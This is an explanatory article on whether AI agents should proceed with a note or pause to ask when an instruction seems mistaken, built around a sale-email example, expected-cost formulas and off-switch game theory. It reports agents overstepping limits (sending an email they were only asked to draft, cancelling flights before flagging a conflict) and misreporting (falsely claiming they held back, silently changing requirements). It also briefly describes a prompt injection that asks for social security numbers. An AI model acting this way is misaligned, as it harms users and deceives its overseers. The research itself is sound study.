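# When an instruction looks mistaken: proceeding with a note or pausing to ask

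## Three ways to respond to an instruction that looks wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take instructions in ordinary language, and some of those instructions contain mistakes. An instruction is mistaken if, because of a user's error such as a wrong date, a missing "not" or the name of the wrong folder, following it to the letter would not give the user what they want. An assistant that suspects such an error must decide whether to continue the work and when to tell the user about the doubt. This mattered little while assistants only wrote text, because the user read the text before doing anything with it, but many assistants can now send email, change files and spend money.

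Suppose a shop owner in 2026 tells an assistant, "Email our 4,000 customers that the sale starts on Monday 14 June." In 2026, 14 June is a Sunday, so at least one of the weekday and the date is wrong, but the assistant can't tell which from a calendar. The sale may start on Sunday 14 June or Monday 15 June. The owner may also have copied the line from a 2021 announcement, when 14 June was a Monday, in which case both the weekday and the date could be wrong.

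### Drafting the email and sending it

Suppose that the assistant can only draft the text. It can still let the owner know of the doubt in three ways.

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to announce a sale starting on "Monday 14 June", but 14 June is a Sunday. The assistant can flag and proceed, which means doing the task and stating the suspected error before or alongside the work, without waiting for a reply. It writes "Monday 15 June" in the announcement and adds a note at the top explaining the change and asking the owner to correct it if the sale opens on Sunday. The assistant can instead pause for confirmation, which means stopping before the doubtful step and waiting for the user's answer. In this case, it asks which day the sale starts before writing the announcement. The third option is to act, then annotate, which means completing the task and reporting the suspected error, or the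 assumption made, only afterwards. The owner gets the finished announcement with a note about the date underneath.

In a chat window, it makes little difference whether the note is above or below the draft, because both arrive in one reply and the owner can read all of it before copying anything into a mail program.

If the same assistant can also use the shop's mailing service, it becomes an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools (programs that the model can call), usually over many steps. Sending the email is a side effect, meaning a change that an action makes in the world beyond the text of the reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives sending emails, deleting files and buying tickets as examples. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when to hold back, makes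 a similar distinction among the tools in its test environments. Lookup tools only read, verify tools check something without changing it, and commit tools change the state of the environment. In the sale example, opening the customer list is a lookup and sending the email is a commit.

An agent can cross that line without being told to. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to draft a rejection email and the agent sends it to the recipient.

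Once the agent can send, the three responses have very different results. The table sets them beside two silent ones.

| Response | When the owner learns of the doubt | Does the mailing wait for an answer? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and proceed | Before or during the mailing | No | States that 14 June is a Sunday and sends the email with "Monday 15 June" |
| Pause for confirmation | Before the mailing | Yes | Asks which day the sale starts and sends nothing until the owner answers |
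| Act, then annotate | After the mailing | No | Sends the email with "Monday 15 June", then reports the change |
| Silent compliance | Never, from the agent | No | Sends "Monday 14 June" as the owner wrote it |
| Silent correction | Never, from the agent | No | Sends "Monday 15 June" and does not mention the change |

A flag now helps only if the owner is watching and can stop the mailing while it runs. If the email is sent with a separate note to the owner about the date, 4,000 people already have the email by the time the owner reads the note. If the sale opens on the Sunday, the owner has to write to all of them again. The note still has some value because the owner can correct the error before customers arrive on the wrong day.

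Agents sometimes report a problem late because they noticed it late. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, and seven of them cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it went ahead and then claimed that it had not. Such a claim does not count as annotation, because it leaves the user believing something false.

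### What silence hides

An agent that complies silently hides the error from the owner, who goes on thinking the instruction was sound. The first person to point out the impossible date may be a customer. The owner also cannot tell afterwards whether the agent missed the mismatch or saw it and kept quiet.

Silent correction also hides the agent's guess. Even if the guess is right and the customers get a correct email, the owner still has the wrong date in mind and may print it on the shop's posters. A wrong guess puts a date in the email that the owner never gave, and the agent's reply doesn't explain where it came from. The better an agent usually guesses, the less reason the owner has to check its work, so a rare wrong guess can end up in many places before anyone finds it.

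Models differ in how often they tell users about such problems. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks. When a user's requirements could not all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative, with exceptions among the smaller versions. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making that clear. The harm may only appear later. The paper describes a traveller who relies on public transport, books a place to stay based on an agent's plan, and then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

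### Questions and permission prompts

An agent that stops can show the user a clarifying question or a permission prompt. A clarifying question is for finding out what the user wants when the instruction leaves it unclear, for example, "Does the sale start on Sunday 14 June or Monday 15 June?" A permission prompt is a request to approve one specific action, and it usually comes from the software around the model. The user might see "Send this message to 4,000 recipients?" with buttons to allow or refuse it.

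The software can show that permission prompt for every large mailing, whether or not the date looks odd. An owner who presses "allow" has approved the sending but may not have thought about the date. A permission prompt can therefore halt the work without anyone learning of the doubt, so it is not a pause for confirmation in the sense used here.

Researchers count questions differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, count a reply as asking a clarifying question even when it also gives an answer, so a draft that ends with a question would qualify. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, count any explicit request to the user for permission or task-relevant information, but exclude checks that an agent runs by itself. Their definition covers both clarifying questions and some requests for approval.

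Many of the questions agents ask have little to do with doubt. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. On tasks that called for an action, the agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. A high rate of asking may therefore show only that agents respect a user's wish to approve the work. It is weak evidence that they would notice a mistake in an instruction, such as a date labelled Monday that falls on a Sunday.

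### Mistaken, underspecified and harmful instructions

People often discuss mistaken instructions together with two other kinds that call for different handling. In the shop, the three would look like this:

- **Mistaken:** "Email our 4,000 customers that the sale starts on Monday 14 June."
- **Underspecified:** "Email our customers about the sale", with no date anywhere in the conversation.
- **Harmful:** "Email our customers that their accounts are locked and ask for their card numbers."

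An underspecified instruction leaves out something needed to settle what the user wants, but nothing in it is wrong. Asking about it gives the agent information it didn't have. When the agent asks about an instruction that looks mistaken, it sends the user back to something they believe they have already said, and they may well answer that they meant it, since odd instructions are sometimes correct. For example, if the owner had announced a 90% discount to clear the stockroom, the agent might have suspected a typo.

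A harmful instruction would injure someone if the agent carried it out as the user means it. Asking "did you mean this?" doesn't help, because the answer is yes. OpenAI's account of risks also separates misunderstood instructions from harmful ones. An assistant that deletes every file when told to "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood its task, which is a different failure from obeying a user who wants to do damage. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish refusals of malicious requests from their own subject, well-meant tasks that an agent should not carry out as given.

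Most of the research on when to ask deals with underspecified instructions. Huang and colleagues wrote six altered versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. None of the six types is defined by a false statement. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed or blurred details in research questions, then sorted the agents' replies into "Ask", "Assume" (the agent states an assumption and goes on) and "Unaware". Ask corresponds to pausing, and Assume is close to flagging and proceeding. Unaware was the most frequent label for every agent they tested. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also start from underspecified queries. Models often respond to such queries by committing to a single reading.

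This emphasis is reasonable because gaps seem to be more common than errors. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online services, then picked out the problematic ones. Of these, 56.0% lacked key information, 11.3% contained a reference with several possible meanings, 17.3% contained errors such as a mistyped password, and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. But the volunteers invented their requests for the study, so they had no real details, such as the date of a sale, to get wrong. The share of errors in real work could be quite different.

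*Mis-prompt* (2025) is one of the few tests aimed at errors in the prompt itself. It scores separately how well a model identifies the error, corrects it, and guides the user towards a better request. For the sale email, the model would point out that the weekday and the date disagree, propose Monday 15 June, and tell the owner what to confirm. The scores cover the content of the reply but not whether the model waited for the user before acting, which matters most once an agent can send the email itself.

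Results on underspecified instructions carry over only partly to mistaken ones. An agent can spot an underspecified instruction by seeing that a detail is missing, but to spot a mistaken one it has to compare the details it was given with each other or with something it knows, such as the calendar. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests assistants that recommend products and the like, models noticed the problem in 10.0% of underspecified requests, against 62.9% to 76.8% for the other groups of flawed requests, which included requests that relied on data the system did not hold. *AgentAbstain* found the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues gave agents a sound and a flawed version of each task and counted the pairs in which an agent completed the sound one and held back on the flawed one. The average was 40% where information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% where the user's own constraints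 contradicted each other. A model's record on incomplete requests could therefore understate or overstate its ability to catch a wrong date. Results should carry over more readily for the next step, when the agent already has a doubt and has to choose between asking and going on.

### Preparing the work and holding back one step

An agent can also combine proceeding and asking. It does all the work that the owner can still inspect and change, and pauses only before the step that reaches the customers. With the sale email, it can write the text, load the list of 4,000 addresses, check the links and save the message unsent. Then it asks one question: "14 June is a Sunday. Should the email say Sunday 14 June or Monday 15 June?" Once the owner answers, the agent fills in the date and sends the email.

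OpenAI's rules for its models include a similar example. A user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email that passes the tips on to a team. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant drafts the email, forwards nothing, and asks whether the user really wanted the second part. The suspect instruction came from a web page rather than from a slip by the user, but the assistant should divide the work on the sale email in the same way.

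The order of the steps matters. The agents that cancelled the flight began with the action they could not undo. If they had first looked for a new seat and asked before cancelling, the traveller would have kept the old booking until the contradiction was resolved. Based on their runs, Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that the software around a model let it ask specific questions before any action that depends on an unsettled requirement.

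The mixed response works less well when the doubt concerns an early step. If the agent suspects that the owner named the wrong customer list, most of the preparation may be wasted. The preparation must also have no side effects. If the agent schedules a message in the mailing service, it will go out at the set time whether or not the owner has answered.

Waiting can also do harm. An owner who is at the keyboard loses only a few seconds to the question. But if the sale opens the next morning and the owner is on a night flight, not sending the email could do more harm than sending it with the wrong weekday. The choice depends on how likely the instruction is to be wrong, how much the user would lose if the agent acted on the wrong reading, how fully and quickly anyone could undo the action, and who would bear the burden of undoing it. The agent has to weigh these against the harm from delay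 and the chance that the user notices a question or a note in time. A comparison of expected losses can combine all these factors in one formula.

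## The decision rule for asking or acting

An agent that suspects a mistake can compare the expected cost of asking with the expected cost of going ahead. An expected cost is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its chance of happening. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, with made-up dollar figures. It compares pausing for an answer with proceeding and leaving a note, and it uses six quantities:

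- p is the chance that the agent's reading of the instruction is wrong.
- L is the loss if nobody ever repairs the error.
- u is the share of L that remains after a repair.
- n is the chance that the user notices a note.
- m is the chance that the user, when the agent asks, fails to correct a real error.
- c is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any harm from the delay.

If the agent proceeds with a note and its reading is right, nobody loses anything. If its reading is wrong, the user either notices the note and loses uL after the repair, or misses it and loses all of L. The expected cost is therefore

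p[nuL + (1 − n)L] = pL[1 − n(1 − u)].

If the agent pauses, the user pays c whether or not there was an error. The user also loses L if the reading was wrong and the answer fails to correct it, so the expected cost is

c + pLm.

Pausing is cheaper when

c < pL[1 − n(1 − u) − m].

The right-hand side is the most that a question can be worth when the alternative is a note.

### The sale email in numbers

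In the sale email, the agent reads "Monday 14 June" as Monday 15 June. Suppose this reading has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, and a wrong date would lose $2,000. Suppose also that the owner notices 95% of notes and, when asked, misses 5% of real errors. If the email has gone out, a correction recovers only part of the loss because some customers have already made plans, so let u be 0.6. If the agent has only written a draft, the owner can fix it before anyone else sees it, so u is 0.

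The last two rows of the table use the same figures but assume that the owner heeds questions and notes only 13.6% of the time, a rate taken from research on whether people catch mistakes.

| Case | Proceeding with a note | Pausing | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email, attentive owner | $372 | $30 + c | $342 |
| Draft, attentive owner | $30 | $30 + c | $0 |
| Sent email, inattentive owner | about $567 | about $518 + c | about $49 |
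| Draft, inattentive owner | about $518 | about $518 + c | $0 |

For the sent email, the agent should ask the attentive owner unless asking would cost more than $342. A question that takes a minute to answer costs far less. For the draft, even a quick question is slightly wasteful, because the note does the same job without making the owner wait.

In every row, the owner is as likely to heed a question as a note. If h is that probability, the value of asking simplifies to pLhu. Asking is then better than leaving a note only because it prevents the part of the loss that can't be repaired. If all of the loss can be repaired, asking is no better than leaving a note, however large L is.

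The inattentive owner is a harder case because the expected loss is above $500 whichever response the agent chooses. The agent would do better to reduce p on its own, perhaps by looking up the date on the shop's website. If that lowered p from 0.3 to 0.02, the expected loss from proceeding with a note would be about $38.

Asking can also be worse than leaving a note if the owner reads finished drafts carefully but answers questions in a hurry. Such an owner might miss 5% of errors when reading the draft and 10% when answering a question. For the draft, the value of asking under the formula is then -$30, before counting the owner's time.

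### A note before the mailing and a note after it

The $372 in the table assumes that the owner reads the note after the email has gone out. To allow for a flag that comes before the mailing, split n into two parts. Let n₁ be the chance that the owner reads the note in time to stop the mailing, and n₂ the chance that the owner reads it only afterwards. An owner who stops the mailing loses nothing, so the expected cost of proceeding becomes

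pL[1 − n₁ − n₂(1 − u)].

If the owner is at the keyboard about half the time, n₁ might be 0.5 and n₂ 0.45. Proceeding then costs $192 instead of $372, and the maximum value of asking falls from $342 to $162. If the owner watches the whole time, n₁ is 0.95 and n₂ is 0, and asking adds no value beyond the flag. If the owner is on a night flight, n₁ is 0, and a note written before the mailing is worth the same as one written after it.

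### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Choosing between asking and acting by expected value is an older idea than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

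Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of a response depends on q, the probability that the user wants the service:

expected utility = q × (utility if the user wants it) + (1 − q) × (utility if the user does not).

On a graph, each response is a straight line from its utility at q = 0 to its utility at q = 1. The program should choose the response whose line is highest at the estimated q. The thresholds are the values of q where the highest line changes. The following utilities are invented, but they follow the pattern Horvitz described, in which an unwanted question is less bad than an unwanted action and a wanted action is better without a question first.

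| Response | User wants the service | User does not want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.6q |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2q |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 | q |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing when q is below 0.375, ask when it is between 0.375 and 0.875, and act when it is above 0.875.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program needs to be more certain before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold for acting falls. Horvitz also let users enter their own utilities or, to avoid putting a value on every outcome, set the two thresholds directly.

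LookOut offered unrequested help, but a user who gives a mistaken instruction has already asked for something. Doing nothing is therefore rarely right, and the threshold between asking and acting matters most. The cost formula gives the same kind of threshold. Suppose asking the shop owner costs $20. For the sent email, asking is worth $1,140 times p, so the agent should ask whenever p is above about 1.75%. In Horvitz's terms, it should send without asking only when it is more than 98.2% sure of the date. For the draft, with the table's figures, a question is never better than a note, however unsure the agent is.

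LookOut could also do only part of the task. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to choose. Horvitz preferred doing less but doing it correctly, since a poor guess would have to be undone. An agent that prepares the sale email but holds off on sending it follows the same principle.

Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, a design guideline titled "Disambiguate before acting", divides confidence levels in much the same way. It advises designers to skip the question when the system is confident enough, to ask when it is uncertain, and to consider suppressing the feature when confidence is extremely low. The pattern is for systems that can compute their own uncertainty and list the probable interpretations. For the sale email, the agent could offer "Sunday 14 June" and "Monday 15 June" as buttons. Microsoft warns that such questions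 interrupt the user, that the options may be irrelevant or too similar, and that a failed question can lead to an endless loop of further questions.

The pattern bases the choice on confidence and leaves out the size of the loss. An agent that is 70% sure of the date would treat the draft and the mailing alike, although asking is worth nothing for the draft and up to $342 for the mailing. A designer could correct this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of action.

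### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing. Someone who already has to choose can work it out in three steps:

1. Find the best action on present knowledge and its expected value.
2. For each possible answer, find the best action after hearing it, then average the results by how likely each answer is.
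3. Subtract the first value from the second.

Free and truthful information can't have a negative value for someone who uses it well, because they can always ignore it. It has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Asking which font to use in the sale email might remove a lot of uncertainty, but it would be worth little if the owner would accept any font.

The $342 for the sent email is the value of the information in the owner's answer. It is the difference between the expected cost of sending the email without asking, $372, and the expected cost of sending it after the owner answers, $30. The $30 remains because the owner sometimes confirms a wrong date.

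*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want. For each candidate question, it simulates the possible answers and updates its probabilities after each one. It then computes how much the question would improve the final choice and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. The model asks the question with the highest positive result and repeats the process. When no result is positive, it acts.

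The researchers tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. One experiment combined low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. The model earned 1 point for identifying an animal from a set of 100 and 10 points for identifying a disease from a set of 15, with the same penalty per question in both. In the medical cases, the model using the procedure kept asking questions for several rounds after a method based on a confidence threshold had stopped. The formula recommends this because the same doubt justifies more questions when more depends on the answer.

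The procedure matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the competing methods for each combination. Its results were weaker when the cost per question was high. With Gemini on the mixed game, the procedure scored 5.01 against 3.65 for its best rival at a cost of 0.05 per question. At a cost of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. The procedure was still asking questions whose cost exceeded their benefit, so a formula that is correct in theory can lead to too many questions when a model supplies the estimates.

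The experiments dealt with missing information, so the procedure always had a list of possibilities to choose from. With a mistaken instruction, the agent must first think of the possibility that the user's words are wrong. If "the user meant another date" isn't on its list, asking about the date will seem to have no value.

### When an uncertain machine gains by deferring

Asking before acting gives the user a chance to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot that aims to do what its user wants would choose to let the user switch it off. The choice to ask before acting has the same structure.

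The robot is considering an action that has value U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best option without the human, is the smaller of two amounts:

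- the chance that U is positive multiplied by its average size when positive
- the chance that U is negative multiplied by the average size of the loss.

Neither amount can be below zero, so waiting never does worse. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly better. The human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of U, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result with the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

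Suppose that sending the sale email with the right date is worth $1,000 to the owner, sending it with the wrong date costs $1,000, and there is a 70% chance that the date is right. Sending it at once has an expected value of $400. If the agent waits for an owner who always decides correctly, the email goes out only if the date is right, for an expected value of $700. The gain is $300, which is the 30% chance of an error multiplied by the $1,000 it would cost.

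#### When the human makes mistakes

The result depends on the human's judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

To study people between these extremes, they assumed a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

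σ² × R − |μ| × C.

R measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of the human's judgment. The second is the value lost when the human overrules a robot that is fairly sure. Waiting is better when the first term is larger.

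The email example shows the same balance if the owner can err in both directions:

| Chance that the date is right | Owner's error rate | Value of sending at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | $400 | $650 |
| 70% | 50% | $400 | $200 |
| 98% | 5% | $960 | $930 |

Deferring to a careful owner is worthwhile when the agent is in real doubt. It does harm if the owner answers at random, or if the agent is so sure that the owner's occasional mistakes outnumber its own. The last row shows a gap in the cost formula, because m covers only the user's failure to correct a real error. If users sometimes change a correct reading to a wrong one, the cost of pausing must also include (1 − p) × the chance of such a change × L. With a 2% chance, this adds $28 to the cost of asking about the sale email, and asking is still worth up to $314.

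The balance does not depend on the bell curve or the particular pattern of human error, which are convenient assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Likewise, an agent that is certain what a fallible user wants has no reason to ask.

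Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With more doubt than that, it deferred more and achieved less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. This is a reason for developers not to make agents as doubtful as possible.

#### When asking costs something, or the human lacks information

In the original game, waiting is free. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a more general model in which an AI can act or ask and a human can trust it or oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate costs for asking and for overseeing. In its simplest case, the AI should ask if

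(chance that the human needs to step in) × (loss avoided − cost of overseeing) > cost of asking.

The split is useful for the sale email because the owner has to read the question every time, but has to check the date with a supplier only if the question raises a doubt.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files, and the assistant obtains code for the job. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

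| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 7/4, because the user no longer blocks older code that would have worked.

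Always asking works poorly here because a question carries no information about the code. Garber and colleagues also show that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. A permission prompt for the mailing is likewise more useful if it mentions that 14 June is a Sunday.

### When following orders literally does worse

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action, whereas with a mistaken instruction the human proposes it and the robot has to decide whether to follow it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this second case in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

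In each round of their model, a human gives a robot an order and the robot then chooses an action. Every action has several features, such as speed or price, and the human gives each feature a weight. Only the human knows the weights. The human usually orders the action with the highest weighted total but sometimes orders a worse one by mistake, more often when the totals are close.

The researchers compared two robots. An obedient robot carries out each order as given. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the human's weights, then chooses the action that is best according to the estimate. The result has a short proof:

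1. After each order, the inferring robot can compute the expected value of every available action.
2. The action the human ordered is one of them.
3. A robot that chooses the highest expected value therefore can't do worse, on average, than one that always takes the ordered action.
4. The two robots do equally well over time only if the human never slips.

Step 3 requires the robot to have a correct model of the human and to average over all the weights consistent with the evidence. Other ways of estimating the weights also eventually reach the best possible result, provided the estimates converge on the truth. Once they do, the robot follows an order only when it is the best one. When the human makes more mistakes, the robot can gain more from inference, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence.

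#### How a wrong model reverses the result

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Imagine an agent that orders stock for a shop and knows only the prices. The owner keeps choosing the more expensive of two suppliers because the cheaper one delivers late. The agent's model doesn't include lateness, so it treats these choices as mistakes and orders from the cheaper supplier instead. The owner would be better off with an agent that followed instructions.

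In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot that was missing features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot. They concluded that designers who aren't sure what users care about should include too many features rather than too few.

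The method of estimation also matters. One of their robots uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights under which the orders it has seen are most probable. It follows a new user's first order whenever any set of weights could make that order the best one, and its actions stay the same if it misjudges how often the human makes mistakes. The robot that averages over all plausible weights does better when its model is right but has neither protection.

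Milli and colleagues used the first property to detect a bad model. Their robot obeys for a trial period of ten orders and records how often its model, after a single order, would have chosen the action the human requested. If the model would not nearly always have chosen that action, it is probably missing something, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

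The robots in this study can obey or override an instruction, but they can't ask about it. The study compares silent compliance with silent correction, and its results support correction only when the agent's model of the user is good. Asking is useful because the agent often can't tell whether its model is good. If an owner answers "yes, I know they cost more, but they deliver on time", that prevents an unwanted correction and gives the agent the feature its model was missing.

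### Guesses for p and L

No agent knows the true chance that it has misread an instruction or the true loss if it has. One could object that the formula only turns two guesses into a precise-looking number.

The agent often doesn't need precise estimates, because it only has to know which side of the threshold it is on. If asking about the sent email costs $20, the agent should ask when p is above 1.75%, so it should still ask even if the 30% estimate is 17 times too high. With p at 30%, asking is also right for any L above about $117. Precision matters in close cases, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse.

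A confident error is more serious. Suppose the true chance of a misreading is 30% but the agent puts it at 1%. It then values the question at $11.40, so it sends the email rather than spend $20 on asking. This costs the owner $322 more on average than asking would have. Dong and colleagues compared the models' stated probabilities with how often they were right and found that the two matched reasonably well for guessing animals but less well for medical diagnosis. If that holds more widely, agents may estimate p least reliably where L is largest.

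Developers can reduce the problem by comparing an agent's past estimates with what users turned out to want. They can also follow Horvitz and let the user set the thresholds, since a shop owner knows better than the agent how much harm a wrong date would do. Neither measure helps when the agent never suspects an error, because it then treats p as zero and, following the formula, acts without even a note.

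### One misreading across many users

The formula applies to one user at a time, but a single model may serve millions. If the model misreads "06/07" as 6 July when people in one country mean 7 June, it will make the same mistake for all of them.

Correlation of this kind doesn't change the average loss. If 1,000 shop owners are in the attentive owner's position and each one's agent sends the email with a note, the expected loss is $372 per shop, or $372,000 in total. If the errors are independent, about 300 shops will get a wrong date and the total will be close to $372,000. If the agents are all right or all wrong together, there is a 70% chance that no shop loses anything and a 30% chance that every shop does, for a total of $1.24 million.

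A developer may reasonably care about that difference even if each owner does not. The average can also rise, because repairs take longer when 1,000 shops need help on the same morning. That would raise u in the formula for everyone at once.

A single discovery can correct an error that many agents share. If the agents ask the first 50 owners and most reject the proposed date, the developer can fix the misreading before it reaches the other 950. The formula undervalues those first questions because it counts only the benefit to the person who answers. This is a reason to ask more often when a model or a type of task is new, and less often once the answers have shown that the usual reading is right. The early questions help other owners only if someone collects the answers and looks for a pattern.

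### Rare large losses

L is an average over everything that could follow from the error, and one unlikely outcome can account for most of it. Suppose a wrong date usually costs the shop $2,000 but has a small chance of breaking a contract, which would cost $500,000. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, L is about $2,500 and asking is worth up to $427. If it is 1 in 100, L is about $7,000 and asking is worth up to $1,194. An agent is unlikely to have a long enough record of similar mailings to tell those two chances apart.

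An average also doesn't show whether the user could survive the loss. A shop might absorb many $2,000 losses but close after a single $500,000 loss. Its owner could sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* separates the usual risk-neutral measure, the expected gain in money, from two measures for people who are sensitive to risk: the expected increase in utility and the buying price, which is the most a person should pay for the information. For this owner, the buying price of an answer would be higher than the formula's figure.

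A developer can respond with a fixed rule that the agent must pause before any action whose worst realistic outcome would ruin the user, whatever its estimate of p. The rule protects against bad estimates of tail risk and against an overconfident agent. The objection is that almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so an agent that imagined enough dangers would never stop asking. Users would then begin to approve requests without reading them, m would rise towards 1, and the questions would become less useful in the cases the rule was meant for.

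The rule therefore works only if it covers a short list of actions that could cause irreparable losses. For everything else, the agent can go back to comparing expected losses.

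## Stakes and reversibility

The value of asking about the sale email depended on u, the share of the loss that remains after a repair. To estimate u, an agent has to know who could undo its action, how much work that would take and how long undoing it would remain possible.

### Who can undo an action

| Who can undo it | Example | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, at once | An edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | One command |
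| The user, with effort | A changed setting in the shop's payment account | Noticing the change, finding the old value and entering it again |
| Nobody in full | A sent email, a payment, leaked customer data | A correction, a refund request or an apology, each of which leaves some of the harm in place |

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those beyond repair. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels and attaches a default policy to each. Under these policies, an agent may act freely if the action has no effect, or act and then notify the user if it can restore the earlier state. If a repair has a known and limited cost, the agent should ask or stay within a budget the user has approved. If recovery needs another person or open-ended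 effort, it should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action without explicit authorization.

The two scales grade sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues count it as something the sender can compensate for with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count anything delivered to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting the stored message doesn't make its readers forget it. The right grade depends on what the message contains. A correction would mostly fix the sale email, since most customers only need the right date, but it can't undo an email that sends the customer list to a stranger.

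Irreversible actions appear to be a small part of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers' agents appeared irreversible when Claude classified them. But the share of tasks with an irreversible step could be much higher, because one task can include many calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one.

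### Why the command alone doesn't settle it

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone saved that state in full, the agent or user already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. These conditions depend on the situation rather than the command, so deleting a folder is a minor event on a computer with hourly backups but a disaster on one with none.

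Their experiments show that closing a browser tab has no single grade of reversibility, because the result depends on the environment. They typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. In the Chromium and Firefox setups they tested, the unsaved text came back if the form used a plain text box. In Safari, the same box was empty. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, while forms that saved a copy after every keystroke recovered the final text in all three. The test methods differed between browsers, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference in results.

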